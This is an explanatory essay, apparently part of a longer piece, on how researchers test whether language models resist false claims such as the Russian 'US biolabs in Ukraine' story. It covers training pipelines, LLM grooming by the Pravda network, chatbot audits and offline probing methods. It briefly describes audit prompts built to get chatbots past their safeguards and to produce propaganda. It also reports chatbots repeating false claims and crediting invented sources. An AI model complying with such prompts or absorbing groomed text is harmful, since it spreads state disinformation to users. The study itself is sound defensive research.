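# Testing whether a language model's resistance to false claims comes from its training

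## What could make a language model resist a false claim it has seen many times?

On 11 March 2022, two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian ambassador told the UN Security Council that Ukraine had a network of at least 30 laboratories where scientists, with American funding and supervision, were making plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous. The American ambassador replied that no such weapons laboratories existed, and that the United States had helped Ukraine run ordinary public health laboratories safely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme, according to the UN summary.

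The claim has persisted. UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022) covers the third Council meeting that Russia called about it that year. According to a Ukrainian news report, LB.ua's *Росія знову активізувала дезінформаційну кампанію про американські біолабораторії в Україні* (2026), a Russian deputy foreign minister was still repeating the claim in September 2026, and Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation responded that such stories had circulated in Russian propaganda since 2014. Fact-checkers also continue to respond, including Raymond (2026) in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*.

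The web holds many copies of both the claim and its rebuttals. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that developers collect largely from the web. Some models reject claims like this one and others repeat them. When a model rejects the claim, nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the reason lies in its training or the chatbot found a fact-check through web search before it answered.

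The United States has paid for laboratory work in Ukraine, so the false part of the claim is that the laboratories make weapons. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), a June press release from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. It contains no allegation that any of them makes weapons. The rebuttal is also limited, because the UN official who briefed the Council in October 2022 added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. A test question has to ask about American weapons laboratories, because the answer to "Did the United States fund laboratories in Ukraine?" is yes.

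### From web page to answer

The *training pipeline* is everything that turns raw text into a released model: crawling, filtering, pretraining and post-training. The claim about laboratories can enter or be removed at any of these stages, and two further influences apply once the model is in use.

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages fetched in bulk by programs called crawlers. Site owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file named robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites with such a file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. To the extent that crawlers comply, they lose more journalism than misinformation. This probably affects rebuttals from 2026 more than those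 from 2022. Only 23 per cent of the reputable sites had such a rule in September 2023, so crawlers had plenty of time to collect the early fact-checks.

Accidents of web design also matter. Common Crawl's crawler does not run the scripts that many modern pages use to load their text. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl's archive published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found pages from a pro-China network that had been saved without their text.

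Developers then clean the crawl, which changes how often a claim appears. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model together with its data. The institute's software removes near-duplicate documents, sorts web text by topic and quality score, drops low-scoring pages and repeats high-scoring ones. In one example from the paper, it drops the bottom 40 per cent and includes the top 5 per cent seven times. A falsehood pasted word for word onto a thousand sites may therefore count only a few times, while a thousand rewordings of it may all survive, and a single high-scoring page may count seven times. *Exposure* means whether, how often and in what form a claim and its corrections appeared in the text a model trained on. It can differ a good deal from what a web search would suggest.

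The quality score comes from a classifier, a small model that developers train to recognise the kind of text they want, and it does not measure truth. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) traces much of the benefit of such classifiers to the bad text they remove. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) showed in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style is enough to raise its score. Such a filter will probably reject a spam page about the laboratories, but it may well accept a sober, footnoted article that makes the same false claim.

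The remaining text is used for pretraining. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, training adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or false, so the model learns to continue Russian state media articles in the same way it learns to continue fact-checks.

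This stage produces a *base model*, which tends to continue a rebuttal if given the opening of one. It also tends to continue propaganda, as DFRLab found with an article on the laboratories by the Russian state outlet RT. But learning regularities that hold across many documents, such as what the laboratories do and who owns them, also helps a model predict a very large body of text. *Parametric knowledge* is whatever a model can produce from its weights alone, without being given a document.

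A model's *cutoff date* is the date at which its training text ends. In practice, this date differs between sources. In Olmo 3's training data, the Wikipedia text ends in March 2023 and the scientific papers end in December 2024. Training text with these cutoffs could include the laboratories claim of 2022 and the first rebuttals, but not the press release of June 2026.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. They train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for outputs that pass some check. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained one base model into three kinds of model: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one that learns from rewards alone. The newer *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages in the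 same order.

Post-training uses much less data than the stages before it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the pretraining of the smaller Olmo 3 model, 150 billion for further training on selected text, called midtraining, and 45 billion for the post-training of the whole family, which is less than 1 per cent of the pretraining figure. Post-training can still determine much of how a model answers. A developer can use it to teach a model to correct conspiracy theories, to hedge about wartime accusations or, unintentionally, to agree with whatever the user seems to think. The stages have also become less distinct. About 6 per cent of the main midtraining mix for Olmo 3 is instruction data, which consists of example requests with responses, so even the base model reflects more than what web text alone teaches.

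The remaining two influences take effect when the model answers a question. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's question, and the user usually can't see it. It might tell the model to treat state media with suspicion, and the developer can change it quickly. The *retrieval layer* fetches web pages or other documents for the model to use in its answer. Neither changes the weights. With search on, a model that would repeat the claim from its weights alone may reject it because the top result is a UN press release, and one that would reject the claim may repeat it after retrieving a page from RT.

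### Four histories behind one answer

Suppose a chatbot says there is no evidence of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The answer is right, but the chatbot could have arrived at it in at least four ways.

The claim may be missing from the model's training text, perhaps because the text stops too early or because the crawl or the filters dropped the relevant pages. The model can still answer no, if only because denial is the usual reply to a lurid accusation. This is improbable for the laboratories story in a large recent model, but it is a real possibility for newer claims, and a denial that comes from ignorance can then be mistaken for judgement. A model whose training text ends in 2025, asked whether US intelligence had issued a release about 120 American-funded laboratories, might also dismiss that as a conspiracy theory, even though the release is real.

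The model may have seen the claim in training and learned that it is false, though not necessarily in a way that resembles human belief. Its training text would have contained enough rebuttals, or enough accurate information about the laboratories, to make it likely to deny the claim under many wordings of the question. A model that has learned this should separate the false claim from related facts, denying the weapons programme while confirming the American funding.

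A developer may instead have trained the model to be cautious, by rewarding it for doubting sensational accusations or for staying out of disputes between states at war. The model would then be cautious about the laboratories and anything that sounds similar, so it might also deny or hedge the true statement about funding. It would still do very well on a test made up only of falsehoods.

With search on, finally, the chatbot may have read a correction a second ago. The same model without search could give the opposite answer.

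These histories can overlap. A cautious model may also have learned the facts, and it may have a fact-check in front of it besides.

The difference matters because each kind of resistance fails differently and needs a different remedy. If a chatbot repeats the claim because a propaganda site turned up in its search results, the operator can block the site for immediate protection. This leaves gaps, since ISD's *Link by link* (2025) counted roughly 900 other sites linking to the Pravda network. Researchers suspect this group of about 90 pro-Russian sites of *LLM grooming*, or publishing false or slanted text in bulk so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. But blocking a site is easy, and the operator can extend the block to others the next day.

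The weights have no such switch. DFRLab's researchers write that once harmful text is in them, only a full and very expensive retrain will help. That seems too strong, since post-training also changes the weights and can change the answer even if some trace of the text remains. Still, correcting the weights takes further training of some kind, and people who have already downloaded the old ones keep them. If they run the model offline, it has no search results to correct it, so its resistance to false claims comes only from its training and the prompt.

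### The causal question

The claim that a model's resistance comes from its training is causal. It means that the model would answer differently if its training had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

A little notation helps. Call the share of answers that state the false claim as true the *repeat rate*; it has to be a share because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Write Y(T, S, R) for the repeat rate of a model with training T, system prompt S and retrieved documents R, on a fixed set of questions. If T′ is some other training that the model might have had, the effect of T compared with T′ is

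Y(T′, S, R) − Y(T, S, R).

A positive number means the actual training made the model more resistant than the alternative would have. The model's design and size stay the same throughout.

The size of training's effect depends on the alternative training, T′, used for comparison. If T′ leaves the claim in the pretraining text but removes the rebuttals, a higher repeat rate means that the rebuttals had contributed to the model's resistance. If T′ instead removes the post-training examples that reward caution, a higher repeat rate points to those examples. No such comparison fully isolates the change, because a training run of fixed length must replace a million words of removed fact-checking with a million words of other text, and because two runs on identical text can end with somewhat different weights if they start from different random numbers.

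The documents in R can also hide the effect of training. If a model's weights and its search results are each enough to make it reject the claim, a change in training makes no difference to the answer while search is on, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that training contributed nothing. The same change would affect the answer with search off. This is the main reason to test models without search. Doing so narrows the cause to the weights and the prompt, though it does not show which part of the training was responsible.

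Developers already run comparisons of this form for other purposes. Ettinger and colleagues judged a candidate dataset for Olmo 3 by training a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and comparing the results with those of a matching session on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They tested skills such as mathematics and coding, but the design would work equally well for a false claim. Outsiders can run this comparison on a fully open model such as *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose makers publish the training datasets and saved copies of the weights from successive stages. Anyone can search that text for the laboratories claim and, with enough computing power, train the model again without it. This is not possible with a commercial chatbot whose developer keeps the training text and intermediate versions private.

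## What do tests of chatbots with web search show, and what do they leave open?

Much of the published evidence on chatbots and false claims comes from testing commercial chatbots, which outsiders can question but cannot retrain. Testers ask a chatbot questions, usually with web search available, and count the answers that repeat a false claim. That share has ranged from 5 per cent to about 70 per cent, depending on the test. Much of this work began with concern about a single group of websites.

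### The Pravda network and LLM grooming

The term LLM grooming comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a February report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The report examined the Pravda network, which republishes more than 3 million articles of Russian propaganda a year, in dozens of languages and for countries as far apart as Niger, Japan and Canada. The researchers found the sites so hard for people to use that they suspected language models were the intended audience.

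The stories could reach a chatbot's answers through training, which takes at least months, or through search, which can take only days. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl's archive, so training is a possible route, but it is hard to tell the two routes apart by testing only a chatbot's answers.

### 33 per cent or 5 per cent

The best-known test is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard is a company that rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a catalogue of false claims. Its analysts chose 15 claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025 and put each to ten chatbots in three ways. They asked a neutral question, asked for details as if the claim were true, and made a "malign" request meant to produce misinformation, which in some cases included instructions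 for getting round the chatbot's safeguards.

Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither. When asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

NewsGuard's count of links supports a weaker conclusion than the one it drew, that the network had infected the chatbots. The chatbots repeated false claims in 151 of the 450 answers (33.55 per cent), but only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the repeats came without such a link. Two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources, which accounts for some of these. In other cases the chatbot may have retrieved the claim from a different site, produced it from its weights, or accepted the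 question's premise.

Seven weeks after NewsGuard published, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different number in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts to each of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited the Pravda network, and only four of those used the citation to support the claim.

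They attribute the citations to *data voids*, topics on which little reliable text exists, so that unreliable text dominates search results. Their evidence is which prompts produced the 34 citations. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and the other 20 came from prompts they wrote themselves about details found only in the network's stories on biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Rebuttals of the general laboratories claim are easy to find, but if a new version adds a particular town or a named witness, a search may return only that version.

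The two designs differ in almost every respect.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, including smaller products such as Pi and You.com | Four of the most widely used |
| Claims | 15 that the network had spread | Five prompts adapted from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure details from the network's stories |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign versions for every claim | One fixed set of 13 prompts |
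| Repetition | 45 prompts per chatbot, each asked once | 13 prompts per chatbot, each asked eight times |
| Counts as repeating | Stating the claim as fact, or with nothing more than a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Published | Overall rates, scoring rules and selected examples | Full prompts and the materials for a replication |

Malign prompts made up a third of NewsGuard's test, so if the chatbots had complied with all of them and resisted everything else, they would have repeated false claims 33 per cent of the time. But chatbots also accepted false claims in response to other prompts, including a leading question about Truth Social. Four accepted a claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether it had happened. NewsGuard gave no separate rates for the three kinds of prompt, and a chatbot that agrees to write propaganda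 on request may still give an honest enquirer the right answer.

Differences in scoring probably explain less of the gap. If the other study had used NewsGuard's stricter rule, and all 30 answers that cited the network without supporting the claim had counted as failures, its failure rate would have risen from 5 to 12 per cent. It could have gone higher only if there were also many hedged answers that cited other sites or none.

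There is a good case for the stricter rule. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a later experiment that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, includes an answer from Meta AI about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The chatbot credited the story to the magazine Le Point, which never ran it. It didn't mention that it had found no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

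The results also depend on which products are tested. Gemini gave false answers in 13.5 per cent of cases in both cities, which works out at 14 of the 21 failures that Alyukov and colleagues found. The other three chatbots together failed in about 2 per cent of cases. NewsGuard's ten included products that have done badly in its later tests, and an average over ten chatbots is a poor guide to any one of them.

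The results of Alyukov and colleagues may also reflect the date of their test, 22 April. NewsGuard's report and the coverage of it were already online, and five of the test's 13 prompts came from that report, so a chatbot with web search could find the correction. An informal retest published that November by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) fits this explanation. ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the Truth Social and effigy claims and linked to fact-checkers. Companies can also repair individual answers. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those queries no longer produced a summary.

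NewsGuard defends its design by saying that the three kinds of prompt reflect how people use chatbots, including people who want to make propaganda. It withheld the results for individual products because, it said, the problem was systemic. Alyukov and colleagues object that nobody can check the figure without the full set of prompts. According to a hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it wrote prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question. That account is second-hand, but NewsGuard's published examples include leading questions of this kind.

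The 5 per cent figure is also uncertain. Asking a chatbot the same question eight times adds little information if its verdict rarely changes, and three of the four chatbots gave inconsistent verdicts only 3 to 4 per cent of the time. The result therefore depends much more on the 13 prompts than on the 416 answers, and a different 13 prompts might have given 2 per cent or 15 per cent.

The finding about data voids also doesn't count against grooming as strongly as the study's title suggests. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of prompts, whereas a void would produce them only on obscure topics. But a network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many obscure topics, whether or not anyone planned it. The researchers concede that a campaign could target such gaps, but reply that the Pravda network translates everything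 in bulk and doesn't seem to target anything in particular. That reply addresses only the network's intent. Citations to web pages are also evidence about search rather than training. If the network's text had changed a model's weights, the model might give a false answer with no citation, and counting links would miss it.

### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard has kept testing chatbots, using new claims each time. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the false information rate rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28 per cent for January 2026, based on eleven chatbots and ten claims.

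The apparent doubling is partly due to the chatbots answering more prompts. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*, a summary of the August audit, reports that they declined 31 per cent of prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, as they became more likely to answer questions about current events. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers therefore rose from about 26 per cent to 35 per cent. Web search may have contributed to this smaller rise by supplying unreliable pages, but the models and the claims had also changed.

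NPR's July 2026 experiment produced more favourable results. NPR asked six chatbots with web access about 15 claims spread by Russia, China or Iran, using a neutral and a leading question for each claim but no malign one. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, even though NPR counted muddled answers as failures. NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines and checked whether the relevant links on the first page offered anything besides the false version. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

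That same month the British think tank Demos published a study of a single Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is a fake human rights organisation under US and EU sanctions. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine (2026) took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German. Of the 3,000 answers, 16.6 per cent endorsed the foundation's stories or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the topic without warning the user about the source, and about half rejected the claims.

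The Global Disinformation Index found the highest rate, in a test that deliberately targeted data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) used questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 per cent of 128.

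An answer counted as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to Moscow and then cast doubt on it. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's announcement and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or roughly 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and roughly 34 per cent. Answers to the same question also varied. Mistral was asked about Volnoye eight times, and its replies ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to confirming it outright.

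In the NPR test, 25 per cent of answers failed on recent propaganda from three states. In the Demos test, 16.6 per cent favoured one sanctioned outlet. In the GDI test, 70 per cent mentioned claims that the researchers had selected because reliable coverage was missing. These tests measured different things, so their figures cannot form a trend or a ranking. The GDI figure also does not measure how often an ordinary user would meet such an answer.

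Citation rates can also be mistaken for rates of repeating falsehoods. In 2026 the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimated that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine every month. The last step of the calculation multiplies by about 18 per cent, the rate at which chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Of the answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected, 34 cited the Pravda network, but 30 of those did not support the false claim.

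### Why the cause stays open

Take two chatbots, A and B, that face the same questions. In the notation introduced earlier, where Y is the repeat rate, T the training, S the system prompt and R the retrieved documents, an audit measures

Y(T_A, S_A, R_A) − Y(T_B, S_B, R_B).

All three inputs differ at once, and the models usually differ in design and size too. If A does better, the reason may be its training, a better search engine, or an instruction from its developer to distrust state media.

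Comparing more chatbots doesn't solve this, because a developer that takes false claims seriously tends to use several protections. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and blocks untrustworthy domains when its chatbot searches. Meta described protections to NPR that range from filtering the training data to safety training. If developers that filter their training data more also restrict search more carefully, a resistant chatbot will tend to have both advantages, and the audit can't separate their effects.

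Testing the same chatbots in different languages comes closer to an experiment. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of eleven chatbots on ten pro-China claims. Excluding answers to malign prompts, the chatbots repeated the claims in 24 per cent of answers in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot denied in English that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

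Lin and Blachez blame the sources available in each language, and the Xinhua citation supports their explanation. But the models also learned Mandarin from a web with a lot of state media, so their weights may be biased in the same direction as the search results. NewsGuard has since changed some references to "models" in the report to "chatbots" to clarify that it tested the models through their chatbot interfaces.

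These audits are even less informative about training because they favour recent claims. NPR's claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the testing took place in mid-July. The Volnoye announcement dates from 19 July, and one of Mistral's answers about it refers to August. A model can hardly have learned in training that a claim is false if the claim is newer than its training text. If it rejects the claim anyway, the remaining explanations are search, general caution or older facts that make the story implausible. The laboratories claim of 2022 is a far better test of training, since every current model could have learned about it in training.

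GDI changed the documents while keeping the model the same, by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. It compared 34 pairs of matched answers, one without the list and one with it. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one with it, yet similar numbers of answers agreed with the claim (10 without the list and 13 with it). If those sites had been the main reason for agreement, removing them should have reduced it sharply. Other pages with the same story may have replaced them, or the wording of the question may have led Claude to agree, and 34 pairs are too few to detect a modest effect. GDI also found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. An answer without links may therefore still rest on a web page, which makes citations a less reliable guide to where a claim came from.

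The direct test is to ask one model about the same claims with search on and with search off, under the same system prompt. Writing ∅ for no documents, the effect of search is

Y(T, S, ∅) − Y(T, S, R).

If a model repeats a false claim in 30 per cent of answers without search and 10 per cent with it, search has reduced the rate by 20 points. The model resisted the claim in the other 70 per cent of answers without search, so that resistance came from the weights or the prompt. If the rate rises with search, the retrieved pages are introducing the falsehood.

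This test is awkward to run on consumer chatbots because many search automatically for some questions and not others, and their hidden instructions may change when the search tool is available. Developers' interfaces (APIs) give a tester more control over both. Demos used models accessed through APIs, and two of the companies complained, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. OpenAI said that the model tested was retired and had never been part of the public ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished its raw models, whose prompts and settings the user controls, from its finished assistant. That is a reasonable complaint about a study of what the public sees, but the raw model is the better thing to test when the aim is to find out where an answer comes from.

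## How is a model tested without search, and how are its answers scored?

*Parametric probing* means questioning a model without search or any other outside source, to see what it can answer from its weights alone. Even then, badly chosen questions or careless scoring can give a misleading result.

### Switching search off, and checking that it is off

A tester can send questions through a developer's API without giving the model any tools, or download the weights of an open model and run them on a computer with no internet connection. Running the weights offline is more reliable because a tester using an API has to trust the developer's description of what happens between the question and the answer.

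Developers differ in whether they let outsiders turn search on and off in the same model. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated. They could ask some of Google's models the same question with search on and off. OpenAI offered its search versions as separate models, so comparing them with the ordinary versions may also pick up differences unrelated to search.

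Retrieved text can change a model's verdicts a good deal. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-14B on claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real claims with verdicts from human annotators. The model judged 75.3 per cent of the claims correctly with no evidence, 78.2 per cent with evidence that the researchers could date to before the claim, and 84.4 per cent when they lifted the date limit.

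To check for a leak, the tester asks about events that happened after the model's training text ends. The answers should be hard to guess, such as a match score or a winner's name, because a model without search has an even chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. A correct answer means either that the model still has access to an outside source or that its training text runs later than the developer says. Asking about successive months can usually distinguish the two, because answers stay correct up to last week if there is a leak but stop being correct at some earlier month if the cutoff is late. Some products search only for certain kinds of question, so it is best to scatter the leak questions throughout the test and word them like the others.

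The system prompt should be empty or a single neutral sentence, identical for every model, and each question should open a new conversation. Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and added a sentence giving the share of AI texts in the study. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 per cent made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. A system prompt that mentions disinformation could probably also make a model more likely to answer "false".

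A test that compares a base model with its post-trained versions should give all of them the same plain text, as Laubrock's study does. If the post-trained versions received the chat format that assistants normally use, the models would differ in input format as well as training.

The tester must also set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), one base model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59.2 per cent at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6 per cent at 2.0. DeVerna and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which makes answers nearly repeatable. Chatbots usually run at a higher temperature, so a test meant to estimate how often users would see a false claim should sample several answers at that temperature.

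Letting the model reason before it answers can also change the result, because reasoning can bring out facts that a direct answer misses. The test is still parametric, since reasoning draws on the weights alone. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models without tools on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that the models had failed to produce directly. It makes sense to run the test with and without reasoning and report the results separately.

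### Choosing claims in pairs

A suitable false claim is well documented, widely repeated and clearly older than the training cutoff of every model tested. It also has to be false as worded, so the claim about laboratories has to mention weapons and not just American funding.

Each false claim needs a matching true claim on the same topic, from about the same time and in the same style. For example, "The United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine" could be paired with "The United States paid for work at laboratories in Ukraine that handled dangerous diseases". Both sound like something from a conspiracy website, so a model that judges claims by how they sound will treat them alike.

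If a test doesn't pair its false claims with true ones, a model can score well by answering "no" to everything, even if it can't tell true claims from false ones. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of whether models can check claims about where a photograph was taken, avoids plain accuracy for this reason. Collections of real fact-checks have a similar flaw because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong. In the part of AVeriTeC that Lu and Setiawan used for their main test, 1,735 of 2,554 claims were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 68 per cent.

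Laubrock used 748 pairs of simple statements that differ in one fact, such as the country a city is in. Pairs like these are closely matched, but they have circulated among researchers for years. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* that scores on such template-made sets had largely reached their ceiling and followed different trends from scores on other data. They suspect that the sets have leaked into training data or that researchers have tuned their methods to these sets. New pairs that stay unpublished until the test is over avoid both problems.

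Adding "not" to a false claim is an unreliable way to make its true partner, because some models misjudge negated statements. Two of Laubrock's base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, judged plain geographic statements almost perfectly. But when the statements took the form "The city of Bokaro is not in China", both models answered "False" nearly every time, whether the statement was true or not. A tester who used negated partners could mistake this response to negation for a general habit of denial.

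A false claim and its true partner should also be about equally well known. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from rarely visited ones. If the false claim made headlines around the world and its true partner appeared in one technical report, a model may reject the true claim because it can't recall the fact.

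### Asking in several forms

One wording can't represent all the ways in which a claim reaches a model. The same claim can take at least five forms.

| Form | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Did the United States run biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine? | What an ordinary enquirer would get |
| Question that presupposes the claim | Why did the United States build its biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine? | Whether the model corrects a false premise |
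| True or false | "The United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine." True or false? | A verdict that is easy to score |
| Multiple choice | What was the purpose of the American-funded laboratories in Ukraine? (with several options) | How the model ranks the false version against its rivals |
| Text completion | "The purpose of the American-funded laboratories in Ukraine was to" | What a base model writes when it continues the text |

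The true claims paired with the false ones are put to the model in the same forms. For example, "Why did the United States pay for laboratory work in Ukraine?" has a true premise, so a model that corrects it has made a mistake.

A tester can score true-or-false and multiple-choice questions without having the model write an answer. At the point where the answer would begin, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each of the two answers, Laubrock added up the probabilities of different spellings of the same word and took the logarithm of the total, then subtracted one logarithm from the other. This graded score can show a shift toward one answer before the model's answer changes. Later tests use it to measure how strongly the model still favors an answer when a prompt pushes it toward the other.

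The order of the options can largely determine this score. One of Laubrock's base models labelled 89 per cent of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none with the order reversed. Laubrock therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. Calderon and colleagues shuffled their four options so that the correct one appeared twice in each position over eight attempts. Laubrock also excluded conditions from the main comparisons if the two answer words together received less than 30 per cent of the model's probability. In those conditions the model would mostly have written something else, so its preference between the two words is a poor guide to what a user would see.

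Sentence completion suits base models but is a weaker test of assistants. Calderon and colleagues found that post-trained models can continue a sentence in several reasonable ways without stating the fact being tested, so they added a version in which a direct question followed the same passage. The opening words should be neutral, because a base model tends to continue with whatever slant they have. A different test gives a model the start of a known text to see whether it reproduces the rest, which can help show whether the model saw that text in training.

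A model's answers can differ between question forms for reasons unrelated to misinformation. Calderon and colleagues asked some questions in reverse, for example which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where that band first played. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Models had no such difficulty with the reverse questions when they were given answer options. A model may therefore pick the correct account of the laboratories from a list but fail to give it in answer to an open question, so it makes sense to report each form separately.

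Each form also needs several wordings. Evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost accuracy on multiple-choice science questions after rewording. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between phrasings close to the source text and more natural ones, and found no significant effect. However, they compared whole distributions of scores, in which a gain on one fact can offset a loss on another. A test of 20 claims is too small to rely on such offsets, and one unlucky wording could decide the result for a claim.

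The test can also be run in other languages. For example, asking NewsGuard's questions about China with search off would show how much of the gap between English and Mandarin remains without search results. But a model may decline to answer far more often in some languages. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that asking models to state a verdict on claims in languages other than English produced refusals or similar behaviour in up to 58 per cent of cases. Counting those responses as resistance would make a model look safer in languages it handles poorly.

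### Four kinds of answer

Each answer falls into one of four categories. An answer *repeats* the claim if it states the claim as true, and *corrects* it if it states that the claim is false. It *declines* if it gives no verdict, for instance by citing a lack of information. It *hedges* if it presents both versions without indicating which is right.

Merging any of these categories can change the result completely. If a model declines to give a verdict 80 per cent of the time, corrects the claim in 16 per cent of answers and repeats it in 4 per cent, its repeat rate is 4 per cent across all answers but 20 per cent among those that give a verdict. The repeat rate can also rise just because a later version declines less often, as in NewsGuard's audits.

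Long answers raise the same problem for each statement they contain. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from its weights alone, then checked a random sample of its statements against Wikipedia and other web sources. The sources supported 68.4 per cent of the statements, refuted 1.2 per cent and left 30.5 per cent unsettled. The model's error rate would be about 1 per cent if the unsettled statements counted as true and about 32 per cent if they counted as false.

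Models should have a way to abstain. DeVerna and colleagues added "Not Enough Information" to PolitiFact's six ratings, but excluded it from their main scores because it wasn't the right answer for any claim. For the measures that follow, the simplest rule is to use only answers with a clear verdict and report the shares of declined and hedged answers next to the result. Recalculating with those answers counted as failures to call the claim false shows whether the conclusion depends on the rule.

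### Discrimination and response bias

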